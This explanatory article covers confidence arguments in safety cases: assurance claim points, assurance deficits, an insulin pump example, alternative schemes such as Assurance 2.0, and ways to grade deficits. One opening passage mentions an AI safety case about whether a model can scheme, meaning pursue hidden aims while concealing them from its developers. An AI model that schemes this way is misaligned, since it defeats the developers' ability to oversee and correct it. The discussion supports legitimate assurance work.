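# Overall Confidence Arguments in Safety Cases: Compensating Weak Evidence, Finding Shared Weaknesses and Choosing Which Claims to Justify

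## Safety arguments, confidence arguments and assurance deficits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition follows a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard, which also requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Developers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil and gas installations and medical devices. The readers are mostly people with a decision to make about the system, such as the customer who will accept it, the independent assessor and the regulator who can refuse it. AI companies have begun to write safety cases too. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model lacks the ability to scheme, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety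 Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no analysis in it of how much confidence its claims needed.

Confidence differs from safety, though the two are easily confused. "The brakes stop the train within the required distance" is a claim about the train, and it depends on a claim about the evidence, such as "The brake tests were thorough enough to rely on", which matters only because of that dependence. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed that developers write two arguments instead of one: a safety argument, which deals directly with the hazards and what the developers have done about them, and a confidence argument, which explains why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument.

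The vocabulary has since shifted a little. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the field, defines "assurance" as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. Safety cases are one kind of "assurance case"; others address security or availability. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, covers all kinds of assurance case and calls the safety argument the "risk argument".

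### A small safety argument

Readers of continuous prose often have trouble telling claims from the reasons for them, so many engineers draw the argument. A common notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and was influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the current definition. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. A context element supplies information that the claim or the reasoning needs to have a definite meaning. Solid arrowheads show support, and hollow arrowheads show context.

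Hawkins and colleagues use one small argument throughout their explanation. In plain text it looks like this:

```
G1  System is acceptably safe to operate
|
■  ACP1
|
S1  Argument over all hazards ----■ ACP2---- Con1  Hazard list
|
+-- G2  Hazard 1 mitigated ----■ ACP3---- Sn1  Evidence about hazard 1
|
+-- G3  Hazard 2 mitigated
```

The top claim, G1, is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The strategy, S1, is to go through each hazard on the hazard list, Con1. This gives two claims, one for each hazard. Sn1 is the evidence that the developers have dealt with hazard 1. The claim about hazard 2 has no evidence yet. In a finished diagram it would need either evidence or a small hollow diamond to show that the author has left it undeveloped on purpose. The black squares are assurance claim points, which link to separate confidence arguments.

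The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that using it does not establish that the argument is true. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes GSN's semantics as largely informal, so a reader cannot compute from the diagram how strongly G1 follows.

The tree is also less like a proof than it looks. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion: if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal. If Socrates is actually a cat, as in an example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance, the argument is still valid but unsound, because one of its premises is false. Safety cases contain some deductive steps, but most are inductive, so the probable truth of the premises makes the conclusion only probable. Even if both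 hazard claims in the diagram are true, the system could be unsafe because of a third hazard that nobody thought of, or because two risks that are tolerable separately are intolerable together. The step from Sn1 to G2 is also inductive, because the tests can all pass without including the one input that would cause an accident.

### Three kinds of assertion

Each arrow in the diagram stands for something that the author takes for granted. Hawkins and colleagues call these steps assertions, and they describe a documented safety argument as merely a position that collects its assertions together. The argument is convincing only if somebody can justify them. An assurance claim point shows where a justification belongs. The author marks the relevant link with a solid black square, whose label refers to the matching confidence argument. That argument may be a paragraph of text, a goal elsewhere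 in the diagram or a separate module. The GSN standard first included the squares in its third version, in May 2021, ten years after the original paper.

An **asserted inference** is the step from smaller claims to a larger one. In the example, it is the assumption that mitigating hazards 1 and 2 is enough to make the system acceptably safe. Its claim point, ACP1, sits on the link between the top claim, G1, and the strategy, because the two hazard claims support G1 jointly. A claim point on the arrow from the strategy to G2 alone would leave readers unsure whether the confidence argument covered the whole inference or half of it, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises against putting one there. This inference is usually not hard to justify, since arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy in safety engineering, but an unusual strategy would take more work.

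An **asserted context** is the implicit claim that a cited piece of background is the right one. ACP2 sits on the link to the hazard list. The confidence argument there needs to show that the list is appropriate, meaning that it fits this system, application and environment, and that it is trustworthy, meaning free from errors and omissions. How the engineers compiled the list is relevant to its trustworthiness. A meticulous list for last year's model would be trustworthy but inappropriate. In 2011 a single square covered both properties. The 2021 standard puts the square for appropriateness on the link and the square for trustworthiness on the context element itself.

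The hazard list also shows how a claim point changes an argument. The first version of the diagram in the 2011 paper includes an assumption that "all hazards are completely and correctly identified". In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. This one matters a great deal, because a missing hazard would undermine the top claim however strong the rest of the argument was. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group removes the assumption in its guidance once ACP2 is in place, because the completeness of the list now needs an argument.

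An **asserted solution** is the step from evidence to the claim it supports, and ACP3 sits on the link between the hazard 1 claim and its evidence. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a component that must tolerate certain operating forces, with stress-test results as evidence that it can. The confidence argument has to consider whether this type of stress testing is adequate to support the claim (appropriateness) and whether the testers followed the procedure faithfully (trustworthiness). Hawkins and colleagues note that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. That seems right, because an auditor can check signatures, version numbers and calibration records, but deciding whether a laboratory test resembles ten years of service requires engineering judgement.

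### Assurance deficits

Suppose the evidence in the diagram is a software test report showing that every test passed. Hawkins and colleagues list several reasons the report might still not support the claim. The test cases may not capture the safety requirements. Coverage may be poor, so that parts of the program never ran. The oracle, the rule that determines whether a test passed, may count failures as passes. The testers may have departed from the procedure or mistakenly tested a different version of the software. The results may also have been corrupted between collection and analysis.

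The developers do not know, or do not know well enough, whether any of this happened. An assurance deficit is any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in an assertion. It describes what people know about the system rather than the system itself, so a flawless program with thin test records has a large deficit, and better records would shrink it without changing the code. A deficit by itself is therefore not evidence of danger.

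An assurance deficit may hide counter-evidence, which is evidence against an assertion in the argument. The 2011 paper describes deficits as blind spots, areas of the argument for which nobody has presented evidence. If the developers filled the gap, the new evidence might support the assertion or count against it. The paper's example is a program that must always return a value, which it cannot do if it gets stuck in an infinite loop. Developers can look for such loops with control flow analysis, which traces the paths that execution can take through the code. If they have not done the analysis, they have a deficit, and it is useful to ask how likely the analysis would be to find an infinite loop. The probability may be very low for forty lines of simple code, but considerably higher for a large program with many nested loops.

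Thinking about deficits in this way helps developers search for counter-evidence. Anything might be wrong with a system, so the search has no natural boundary, but a list of deficits gives them a place to start. If they find counter-evidence, what was a gap in the argument becomes an objection to it, which they can draw using the current GSN standard. A dashed arrow runs from the counter-evidence to the part of the argument it challenges, and a cross goes over that part if the challenge succeeds.

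Developers cannot eliminate every assurance deficit. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers could often keep generating evidence forever to gain a little more confidence, so someone eventually has to judge that the remaining deficits are tolerable. That judgement depends on how likely counter-evidence is and how much a false assertion would damage the safety argument.

### Why the authors separated the two arguments

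Before 2011, safety cases usually made a single argument that mixed claims about hazards with claims about test coverage, staff competence and the quality of tools. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the test for including material was often no stricter than "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?", which almost anything passes. Arguments grew large and rambling, and their writers included material "just in case", without explaining its relevance. With so much material, necessary parts were left out without anyone noticing, weak points were easy to overlook, and it was hard to trace the connection between a given claim and an actual risk. Hawkins and colleagues note that many of these problems had appeared in Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

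Their remedy is a strict rule about what each argument may contain. Everything in the safety argument must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard, and every goal must be a claim about the system, its parts or their properties, such as "the pump stops when the reservoir is empty". Claims about how people produced the evidence, such as "the test team was independent of the designers", go into the confidence argument, although the test report itself may appear in the safety argument as a solution. Each part of the confidence argument must justify a particular assertion in the safety argument, so general reassurance about a good company with good processes belongs in neither. This separation gives developers a clearer idea of what each argument still lacks, and reviewers can go straight to the assertions with weak support.

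How well this separation works is less certain than the reasoning behind it. The 2011 paper reports greater clarity and a smaller core safety argument, but this is based on its authors' preliminary experience, without figures or a comparison group. The SCSC working group used the scheme in its 2021 guidance and added a third argument, for conformance with standards. This shows that practitioners found the idea worth adopting, but the guidance openly builds on the 2011 paper and repeats its reasons almost unchanged, so it is hardly an independent test. The separation also has critics.

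Separating the confidence argument from the safety argument produces a confidence argument at each claim point. Hawkins and colleagues propose joining these into a single overall confidence argument that accompanies the safety argument. They compare this to judging overall risk, where showing that each hazard is acceptable by itself does not show that the total risk is acceptable. Three tasks arise only at this level. First, a shortfall in one part of the safety argument may be acceptable because other arguments and evidence compensate for it, and developers have to justify this by considering both parts together. Second, several lines of argument may share an underlying deficit, so they can fail together and offer less support than the same number of independent arguments would. Third, a large safety argument contains more assertions than developers can practically justify, so they have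 to prioritize the assertions behind the most significant arguments of risk reduction and take care over what they leave out.

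## How the overall confidence argument is put together

Hawkins and colleagues provide a pattern for the confidence argument at a single claim point, in the form of a GSN template with blanks for the assertion and its deficits. For an inference, it looks like this in plain text:

```
Sufficient confidence exists in the inference
|
+-- CC1  Credible support exists for the truth of the inference
|
+-- CC2  The developers have identified its assurance deficits
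|
+-- CC3  The residual assurance deficits are acceptable
    |
    +-- CC4  (one for each deficit)  This deficit is acceptable
        |
        |   at least one of:
        +-- CC5  Significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist
        +-- CC6  The safety argument has low sensitivity to the deficit
```

CC1 covers the reasons to believe the inference. Developers break it into smaller claims until "no reasonable observer would deny" that the evidence cited for each one supports it. Most of these claims are about the development work, such as test plans, software tools or document version control, which Hawkins and colleagues keep out of the safety argument. The stopping rule is undemanding because even very weak evidence can support a claim, so confidence in the inference depends mostly on CC2 and CC3.

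CC2 matters because CC3 covers only the deficits on the list. A deficit that nobody thought of goes unexamined, as a missed hazard does in the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify deficits as completely as practicable, and expect the search to be more systematic when developers take the assertions one at a time. But they offer no structure for arguing CC2, and their worked example omits it, even though it is hard to show that any list of unknowns is complete.

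CC3 is about residual deficits, which remain after developers have done what they reasonably can, for instance by changing the design, restricting how people use the system or collecting more evidence. Developers can accept a residual deficit because it probably hides no counter-evidence (CC5), or because the safety argument would weaken only slightly if the assertion were false (CC6). In the diagram, either reason is enough, but the accompanying text seems to require both. The diagram's rule would let developers accept a deficit in the support for a critical claim because they think counter-evidence is unlikely, without considering what would happen if they were wrong.

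For evidence, the pattern applies the same three claims twice. One branch argues that the evidence is trustworthy and the other that it is appropriate, and each has its own support, list of deficits and case for accepting those deficits. Trustworthiness is usually easier to argue, so a single combined argument could deal mostly with matters such as signatures and version numbers. A separate branch makes developers address appropriateness too. Hawkins and colleagues also adapt this double pattern for context, so a claim point on context or evidence needs six claims, while one on an inference needs three.

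All of these arguments are qualitative. Hawkins and colleagues accept that confidence can be expressed as a probability, but they think people have to reason about the sources of uncertainty first, and they leave quantifying confidence to others.

### An insulin pump with ten claim points

Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument covers five hazards, and the example develops the argument for one of them, hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), which too much insulin can cause. Each claim from G2 to G11 is that the developers have adequately mitigated the named risk.

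```
G1  Insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use
|
S1  Argument over credible hazards
|
+-- G2  Hypoglycaemia
|   |
|   S2  Argument over possible insulin delivery modes
|   |
|   +-- G7  Excess insulin during basal infusion
|   |
|   +-- G8  Excess insulin during meal/correction bolus infusion
|   |   |
|   |   S3  Argument over commanded and uncommanded infusions
|   |   |
|   |   +-- G10  Commanded infusion is in error
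|   |   +-- G11  Uncommanded infusion
|   |
|   +-- G9  Excess insulin during pump priming
|
+-- G3  Hyperglycaemia (blood sugar too high)
+-- G4  Electric shock
+-- G5  Infection
+-- G6  Allergic reaction to materials
```

The pump delivers insulin in three modes. Basal infusion is the slow background supply, a bolus is a larger dose for a meal or to correct a high reading, and priming fills the tubing before use. The argument divides bolus infusions by whether the patient commanded them.

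The diagram leaves out seven context elements, A1 to A7, which supply the documents, lists and definitions that the argument needs. Each context element and each of the three strategies has a claim point. The table lists the ten assertions and a way each could fail.

| Claim point | Assertion | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Mitigating the credible hazards makes the pump adequately safe | Risks that are tolerable separately are intolerable together |
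| A1 | The design documentation is accurate | The documented design differs from the real pump |
| A2 | The list of credible hazards is complete and correct | The list omits a hazard |
| A3 | The details of patient types and usage environments are accurate | Patients use the pump somewhere nobody expected |
| A4 | The definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use" suit the claim | A hospital uses the pump in an unplanned way |
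| S2 | Preventing excess insulin in every delivery mode deals with hypoglycaemia | Blood sugar falls too low for another reason |
| A5 | The list of delivery modes is complete and correct | The list omits a mode |
| S3 | Dealing with commanded and uncommanded infusions deals with every bolus | The two definitions leave a gap between them |
| A6 | The definition of "commanded" is appropriate | It leaves unclear whether an infusion caused by a Bluetooth attack counts |
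| A7 | The definition of "uncommanded" is appropriate | It depends on the definition of "commanded", so a fault there carries over |

Three of the claim points concern inferences and seven concern context. None concerns evidence, because the extract stops before it reaches any. The patterns already call for 51 claims, three for each inference and six for each piece of context. That total does not include any arguments about deficits, and four of the five hazards are still undeveloped.

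Claim point A1 illustrates the arguments about deficits. One deficit is that patients may alter their pumps, so the design documentation no longer describes the pump in use. For CC5, Hawkins and colleagues cite the general view that these patients are responsible, and the absence of any reports of tampering. For CC6, they cite the pump's own consistency checks, which would probably detect an alteration and raise an alarm. The lack of reports is weak support unless someone could have noticed and reported tampering. The checks are better support, provided the patient's alteration leaves them working.

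### Joining the pieces

The structure that joins the pieces is simple:

```
G1  Sufficient confidence demonstrated in safety argument
|
S1  Argument over all argument assertions
|
+-- G2  Sufficient confidence that all asserted inferences are true
|
+-- G3  Sufficient confidence that all asserted solutions are true
|
+-- G4  Sufficient confidence that all asserted context is true
```

For the pump extract, G2 would collect the arguments for S1, S2 and S3, and G4 would collect the seven arguments for context. G3 would be empty until the developers added evidence. Sorting by type makes omissions easy to spot, because a reviewer can check that each link in the safety argument has an entry. It is less helpful for judging how far to trust the hypoglycaemia argument, because two of the relevant pieces are under G2 and three are under G4.

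Filling in every piece of the argument is still not enough, because doubts accumulate much as risks do. Suppose each of the pump's five hazards would kill one user in 100,000 per year, a level the regulator tolerates for a single hazard. Together they would kill about five in 100,000 per year, which may well exceed the limit for the whole pump. Similarly, if the argument needs all ten assertions, and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

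Confidence is only partly comparable to risk. Adding up the risks of separate hazards usually gives a reasonable first estimate of the total, but judging each piece of evidence separately can make overall confidence look too low or too high. Strong evidence elsewhere may make a weak piece harmless, and two lines of argument that look strong may depend on the same doubtful document.

Even the pattern for a single assertion depends on the rest of the case, because judging sensitivity (CC6) requires looking at the other arguments and evidence. This creates a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose the developers accept the risk of a corrupt design document because tests of the pump would reveal any error. Elsewhere, they accept thin records of those tests because the testers worked from a sound design document. Each argument looks fine when read alone, but each relies on the other to make up for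 its weakness, so neither weakness is compensated.

Compensating for weak evidence, finding shared deficits and choosing which assertions to justify don't appear in the diagram for the overall argument. They appear only in the text beneath it, as concerns for developers to address "at the level of the overall confidence argument". Developers who only filled in the diagram would have collected the parts of the argument without doing any of these three tasks.

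### What changed in the 2021 guidance

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group keeps the three tasks in its guidance, in almost the same words. It drops the diagram above and the remark that a truly comprehensive overall argument would cover every assertion. In 2011, full coverage was the ideal, and leaving assertions out was a concession for large arguments. The working group treats selecting assertions as normal. It asks for explicit confidence arguments mainly where an assertion is important, unusual or hard to justify, and other assertions need no claim point.

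This is more realistic, given how quickly the pump's claims multiply, but it makes the diagrams harder to read. If an author intends to mark every link, a link without a black square is unfinished. Under the 2021 guidance, a missing square could mean either that the author thought the assertion too obvious to need an argument or that the author overlooked it.

The third argument in the guidance is for conformance. It starts from the requirements in a standard or regulation, while the risk argument starts from the hazards. The guidance's example, for the aircraft software standard DO-178B, includes an argument that the software will not raise floating-point exceptions (errors in arithmetic with decimal numbers) while it runs. Showing conformance can take this much argument because standards often need interpretation. For instance, a standard may set only broad goals, or developers may be able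 to meet its wording but miss its intent.

The working group says that conformance alone never makes a compelling case that a system is safe, so the conformance argument must not claim that the developers have reduced risk enough. It can refer to the risk and confidence arguments where they already contain the relevant material, and confidence arguments may support assertions in the conformance argument. But the guidance describes the overall confidence argument as accompanying only the risk argument, so it is unclear who should check for a weakness that the risk and conformance arguments share.

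The pump example also changed. Its top level had five claim points in 2011. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's GSN standard of May 2021 shows nine at the same level, because each of the four pieces of context now has two claim points instead of one. The guidance, published three months later, shows seven because it leaves out the claim points for the trustworthiness of the definitions and of the patient details.

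The sources draw the line between trustworthiness and appropriateness differently. For example, the developers may have cited the wrong version of the design document. The 2011 paper and the GSN standard list this deficit under trustworthiness, but the guidance lists it under appropriateness. This does no harm if one person writes both arguments, but if two people divide the work, each could reasonably assume that the other has dealt with it.

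### Whether confidence needs its own argument

The guidance understandably has no claim point for the trustworthiness of a definition, since a definition cannot be false in the way that a test report can. Rushby (2015), a computer scientist at SRI International, goes much further in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* and accepts claim points only on evidence, though he agrees that confidence claims should stay out of the main structure of goals. He thinks a claim point on an inference confuses a reason with a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false. A strategy in GSN can already have a justification attached, which gives the reason for taking the step. He also follows a proposal by Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, that context elements should only explain what terms mean, which would leave nothing in them to doubt.

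Under Rushby's rule, the pump extract would lose all ten of its claim points. S1, S2 and S3 would become justifications, and the definitions in A4, A6 and A7 would need no argument. But whether the hazard list and the list of delivery modes are complete, and whether the design documentation matches the pump, are questions of fact. Rushby would express these as assumptions or additional premises, so developers would still have to support them, now inside the main argument. The Bluetooth problem would also remain. The definition of "commanded" would need no argument even if it were unclear about attacks, and the argument that uses it may then overlook a way for patients to receive too much insulin.

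In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter way to build confidence into the argument, with reasoning steps that are deductive wherever possible. Where the smaller claims do not quite guarantee the larger one, the safety case's author adds a side-claim to close the gap. In one of their examples, a test process is sound if the test oracle and procedure are sound and the testers tested the actual software. The side-claim is that nothing else threatens the process's soundness, and it needs its own evidence. In the 2011 scheme, this claim would be in a separate confidence argument, marked by a black square. Making it a premise makes it harder to forget, because the step is visibly incomplete without it.

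Assurance 2.0 still uses confidence arguments to some extent. Bloomfield and Rushby have a pattern for adjusting the confidence in a claim. One branch contains the claim with its initial level of confidence, and the other lists possible defeaters, which are reasons why the claim or its support may fail. The author weighs the remaining defeaters and revises the level of confidence. A side-claim states that the list contains all the relevant sources of doubt. This pattern is very close to CC2 and CC3, except that the material is inside the main argument.

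The most direct rejection of a separate confidence argument is in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, by McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) of the Norwegian company DNV. They require a justification for every strategy. They argue that if readers have good grounds for confidence in the justification and in every premise, confidence in the conclusion follows automatically, which "removes the need for a special 'confidence argument'".

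McGeorge and Glomsrud's method borrows contracts from computer science. A contract states that a component will guarantee some property as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. For an example system with three components, they use eight modules of argument. Four show that the system and its components satisfy their contracts. The other four show that the contracts fit together, meaning that another part of the system or its environment provides whatever a component assumes. Experts can develop and verify each module independently. McGeorge and Glomsrud avoid the bulky single argument that worried Hawkins and colleagues by dividing the argument into these modules and by citing established methods without arguing for every detail of them.

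However, the word "automatically" is too strong unless readers are certain of every premise, because small doubts add up quickly, as the ten pump assertions show. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this within an integrated argument. As an example of a plausible rule, they suggest that 15 to 25 claims held with high confidence might together justify only medium confidence.

Integrated arguments also make compensation harder to express. A deductive step needs all of its premises, so a strong premise cannot make up for a weak one, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon. If developers want pump tests to make up for a doubtful design document, they have to cite the tests again under the claim about the document, or make that claim more modest. Either way, a reviewer can examine the compensation as part of the argument, which is better than a general assurance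 that the tests would catch any errors. But somebody has to notice that evidence in one branch is relevant to a weakness in another. The contract-based method makes this less likely, because its purpose is to let experts assure one component without knowing about the others.

The harm a shared deficit does depends on how the claims combine. Suppose two claims are each 90% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs both, a shared deficit does no harm, because the chance that both are true is 81% if they are independent and 90% if they are always either both true or both false. But if either claim is enough, the chance that both are false rises from 1% in the independent case to 10% in the fully dependent one. Checking for shared deficits is therefore most valuable where a safety argument relies on redundancy, such as two protection systems or two lines of argument for the same claim.

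Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence levels only when the claims are independent. Otherwise they recommend Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one claim depends on others. They apply these networks to one reasoning step at a time, but a good side-claim could extend the check beyond that step. For example, if a conclusion relies on two protection systems, the author could add the side-claim that they will not fail together. Supporting it would mean comparing all the evidence in both branches, which is the check for shared deficits that Hawkins and colleagues assign to the overall confidence argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud include no equivalent step. In their method, two modules could each pass independent verification using results from the same faulty simulator, and their contracts would still fit together.

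## Judging how much an assurance deficit matters

In the pattern for a single confidence argument, developers identify the assurance deficits behind an assertion (CC2) and show that the remaining ones are acceptable (CC3). They could easily list trivial deficits, such as doubts about document formatting, and miss one that could lead to a patient's death. They therefore need a way to search for deficits and a way to tell which ones matter.

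### Searching for deficits

Hawkins and Kelly, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, had already proposed a search method in 2009. It borrows the guidewords of hazard and operability studies, which chemical engineers use to work out what could go wrong in a plant. A team takes one part of the plant at a time and applies each guideword to it. For a pipe that should carry coolant, the team uses "none" to ask what happens if the flow stops and "more" to ask what happens if there is too much. Hawkins and Kelly applied five guidewords (none, more, less, as well as, other than) to each step of building a safety argument.

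Kelly had earlier divided that work into six steps. Developers state a claim, define the terms and context it depends on, choose a strategy for supporting it, define what the strategy depends on, and write the smaller claims that the strategy calls for. They repeat these five steps until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. The sixth step is to cite that evidence. Applying five guidewords to each of the six steps gives a team a manageable 30 prompts at most per pass.

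The insulin pump shows how this could work. At one step, its developers cite a list of credible hazards, and the guidewords suggest these deficits:

| Guideword | Possible deficit in the hazard list |
|---|---|
| None | The argument refers to a list that nobody has written |
| More | The list includes hazards that this pump cannot have |
| Less | The list omits a hazard |
| As well as | The list mixes hazards with their causes, so some appear twice |
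| Other than | The list belongs to an earlier model |

"Less" is usually the most serious of these, while "more" mostly wastes effort. The strategy of preventing excess insulin in every delivery mode, for example, covers less than the claim about hypoglycaemia, because a patient who takes a correct dose and then skips a meal can also become hypoglycaemic. For test results, "other than" could mean that the testers ran a different version of the software.

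The guidewords only help if someone on the team has the relevant expertise. Applying "other than" to the definition of a commanded infusion could lead a team to consider Bluetooth attacks, but probably not if the team consists only of mechanical engineers.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) has developers look for challenges to each level of claims before they add the next. A challenge may be a rebuttal, which is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, a record of a failure rebuts the claim that the failure cannot happen. Or it may be an undercutting challenge, which casts doubt on whether the support for a claim is good enough but leaves open whether the claim is true. An assurance deficit can only undercut a claim, unless someone fills the gap and finds counter-evidence.

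His example is another insulin pump, whose hazard log contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. He finds four potential challenges: the design document may not match the pump as manufactured, users may modify the pump, they may ignore the user's guide, and the hazard log may be incomplete. He also finds counter-evidence, because earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the log omits. The developers therefore add allergic reactions to the log and the argument. The 2011 version of the pump also had electric shock as a hazard, but the 2025 version never includes it. Hawkins deliberately simplified the example, so this omission may not be significant, but real developers could also find one missing hazard and stop looking.

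Hawkins wants developers to make these challenges themselves. If only reviewers do it, after the case is complete, the developers have little reason to think about how they might be wrong, and it may be too late to change the design. The weakness of this approach is that people are bad at seeing their own blind spots, though he keeps independent review as a later stage. He also tells developers to concentrate on challenges that could genuinely threaten the safety case. This is sensible, but they must then judge how much a challenge matters before examining it, and he gives no method for doing that.

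Developers who run out of ideas for defeaters could use the seven categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) as a checklist. The team searched two decades of publications for safety arguments with stated defeaters. Many papers had partial safety cases but no defeaters, and the final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters, and the team agreed on the categories. The table gives an example of each category and where it would belong in the 2011 scheme.

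| Category | Drone example | Place in the 2011 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air | Deficit in an inference |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected | Cause of a hazard |
| Validity of evidence | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence | Deficit in evidence |
| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system | Cause of a hazard |
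| Structure | A short circuit damages the only transmitter | Cause of a hazard |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio link | Cause of a hazard |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles | Deficit that nobody can yet specify |

Four of the seven examples are ways for the drone to fail, so they belong in the safety argument. Each points to an assurance deficit only if the developers do not know whether they have dealt with it. A team that copied the whole checklist into its confidence argument would again mix the safety and confidence arguments, which Hawkins and colleagues wanted to separate. The checklist is still useful because it adds knowledge that the guidewords lack. Its adversary category, for instance, would remind the mechanical engineers about Bluetooth. However, the sample is small, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap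 and that a fixed list could discourage people from looking for anything new. They have not yet studied whether analysts find more defeaters with the checklist.

### Grading a deficit

One of the fallacies in the taxonomy is the argument that a drone is safe because it has flown 100 times without trouble. How bad this argument is depends on what "safe" means. A drone that fails on 3% of flights has only about a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure, so the record is decent evidence that fewer than 3% of flights fail. It is almost no evidence that fewer than one in a million do. The developers know equally little about the drone in both cases, but their ignorance matters far more for the second claim.

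Hawkins and Kelly judge the impact of a deficit in two steps. They start with how important the claim is to the claimed risk position, meaning the level of risk that the safety argument says the system has achieved. They then consider how important the deficit is to that claim, taking into account the assurance that other evidence still provides. The result is one of three grades:

- **Intolerable:** the deficit undermines the claimed risk position so badly that the developers have to do something about it.
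- **Tolerable:** the developers may leave the deficit if reducing it further would cost too much for the confidence gained.
- **Broadly acceptable:** the deficit has so little impact that it needs no further work.

Developers should work on tolerable deficits until they are as confident as reasonably practicable. This rule is modelled on the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the grades of deficit correspond to ALARP's three regions of risk.

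ALARP has been used much more in practice. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) describes risk reduction on this principle as a legal requirement for all safety-related systems. Under UK Ministry of Defence guidance, one purpose of a safety case is to document that all identified risks are tolerable and ALARP. UK law lets developers turn down a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) also gives numbers for the regions. It suggests a limit of 1 death per 1,000 people per year for most workers and 1 per 10,000 for the public, and regards 1 per million as broadly acceptable. Even so, Menon and colleagues found common difficulties in interpreting the principle.

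The rule for confidence has no comparable law or numbers, so two engineers could agree on every fact about a deficit and still grade it differently. One might call a missing analysis intolerable because the claim is important, while the other calls it tolerable because the tests went well. Grading the deficit at least requires them to say which of the two steps they disagree about.

The grades are based on sensitivity, which is how much weaker the safety argument would be if the assertion affected by the deficit were false. Sensitivity depends on the rest of the system and argument, so the same deficit can get different grades in different systems. Suppose three pumps use the same software to limit each dose, and the tests of that software covered only part of the code. The engineers think there is a 2% chance that the untested code contains a fault that would allow too large a dose.

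Three pumps have identical code and test records. The first delivers insulin, and only the software limits the dose, so there is a 2% chance that the pump has no working limit, which most people would call intolerable. The second also delivers insulin but has a mechanical stop, which the engineers are 99% sure works. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that neither limit works is 0.02%, so the deficit might be tolerable. The third adds dye to test tubes in a laboratory, where an extra dose spoils a sample. Its deficit is broadly acceptable from the first step, because the claim about doses has almost nothing to do with safety.

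A deficit's grade can therefore go out of date even when the deficit itself has not changed. If the manufacturer later removes the mechanical stop, the gap in the software tests becomes intolerable, even though the software is the same. Developers who record the grade without the reason for it are unlikely to notice.

In a similar case from the published pump examples, Hawkins and colleagues (2011) accepted the possibility that patients might alter their pumps, partly because the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. In the 2025 example, the developers reject the challenge altogether, because they see no credible way to modify the pump after it leaves the factory and their tests show that it is tamper-proof. This answer is stronger if it is true, but it relies heavily on the tests, which can cover only the kinds of tampering that somebody thought of.

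The two-step judgement considers how important a deficit is, but not how likely it is to hide a problem. Hawkins and colleagues (2011) consider both likelihood and damage, leave both to expert judgement, and say that the cost of addressing a deficit should reflect the resulting risk. They do not use the three grades. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's 2021 guidance omits both the grades and the comparison of cost with risk. Developers still have to judge when they can tolerate a deficit and justify the decision in the confidence argument, but the guidance gives them no standard for deciding what is tolerable. The group lists proportionality among the topics for future papers.

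### Four ways to respond

When a deficit is too serious to leave, Hawkins and colleagues offer four responses:

1. **Change the design.** If the developers cannot show that the software is reliable enough, they can add a hardware backup.
2. **Change the operation.** They can limit the conditions in which people use the system.
3. **Change the safety argument.** They can add an independent source of evidence for the claim.
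4. **Add evidence to the confidence argument.** They can increase the coverage of the software tests, for example.

Only the fourth response necessarily shrinks the deficit itself. A hardware backup makes the developers' ignorance about the software less dangerous without reducing it. Restricting the conditions of use can make some unknowns irrelevant. If nobody uses the pump in a hospital, it matters less that nobody has tested it near hospital equipment. Adding an independent source of evidence is the simplest case of compensation. The claim no longer rests entirely on the doubtful source, so sensitivity falls.

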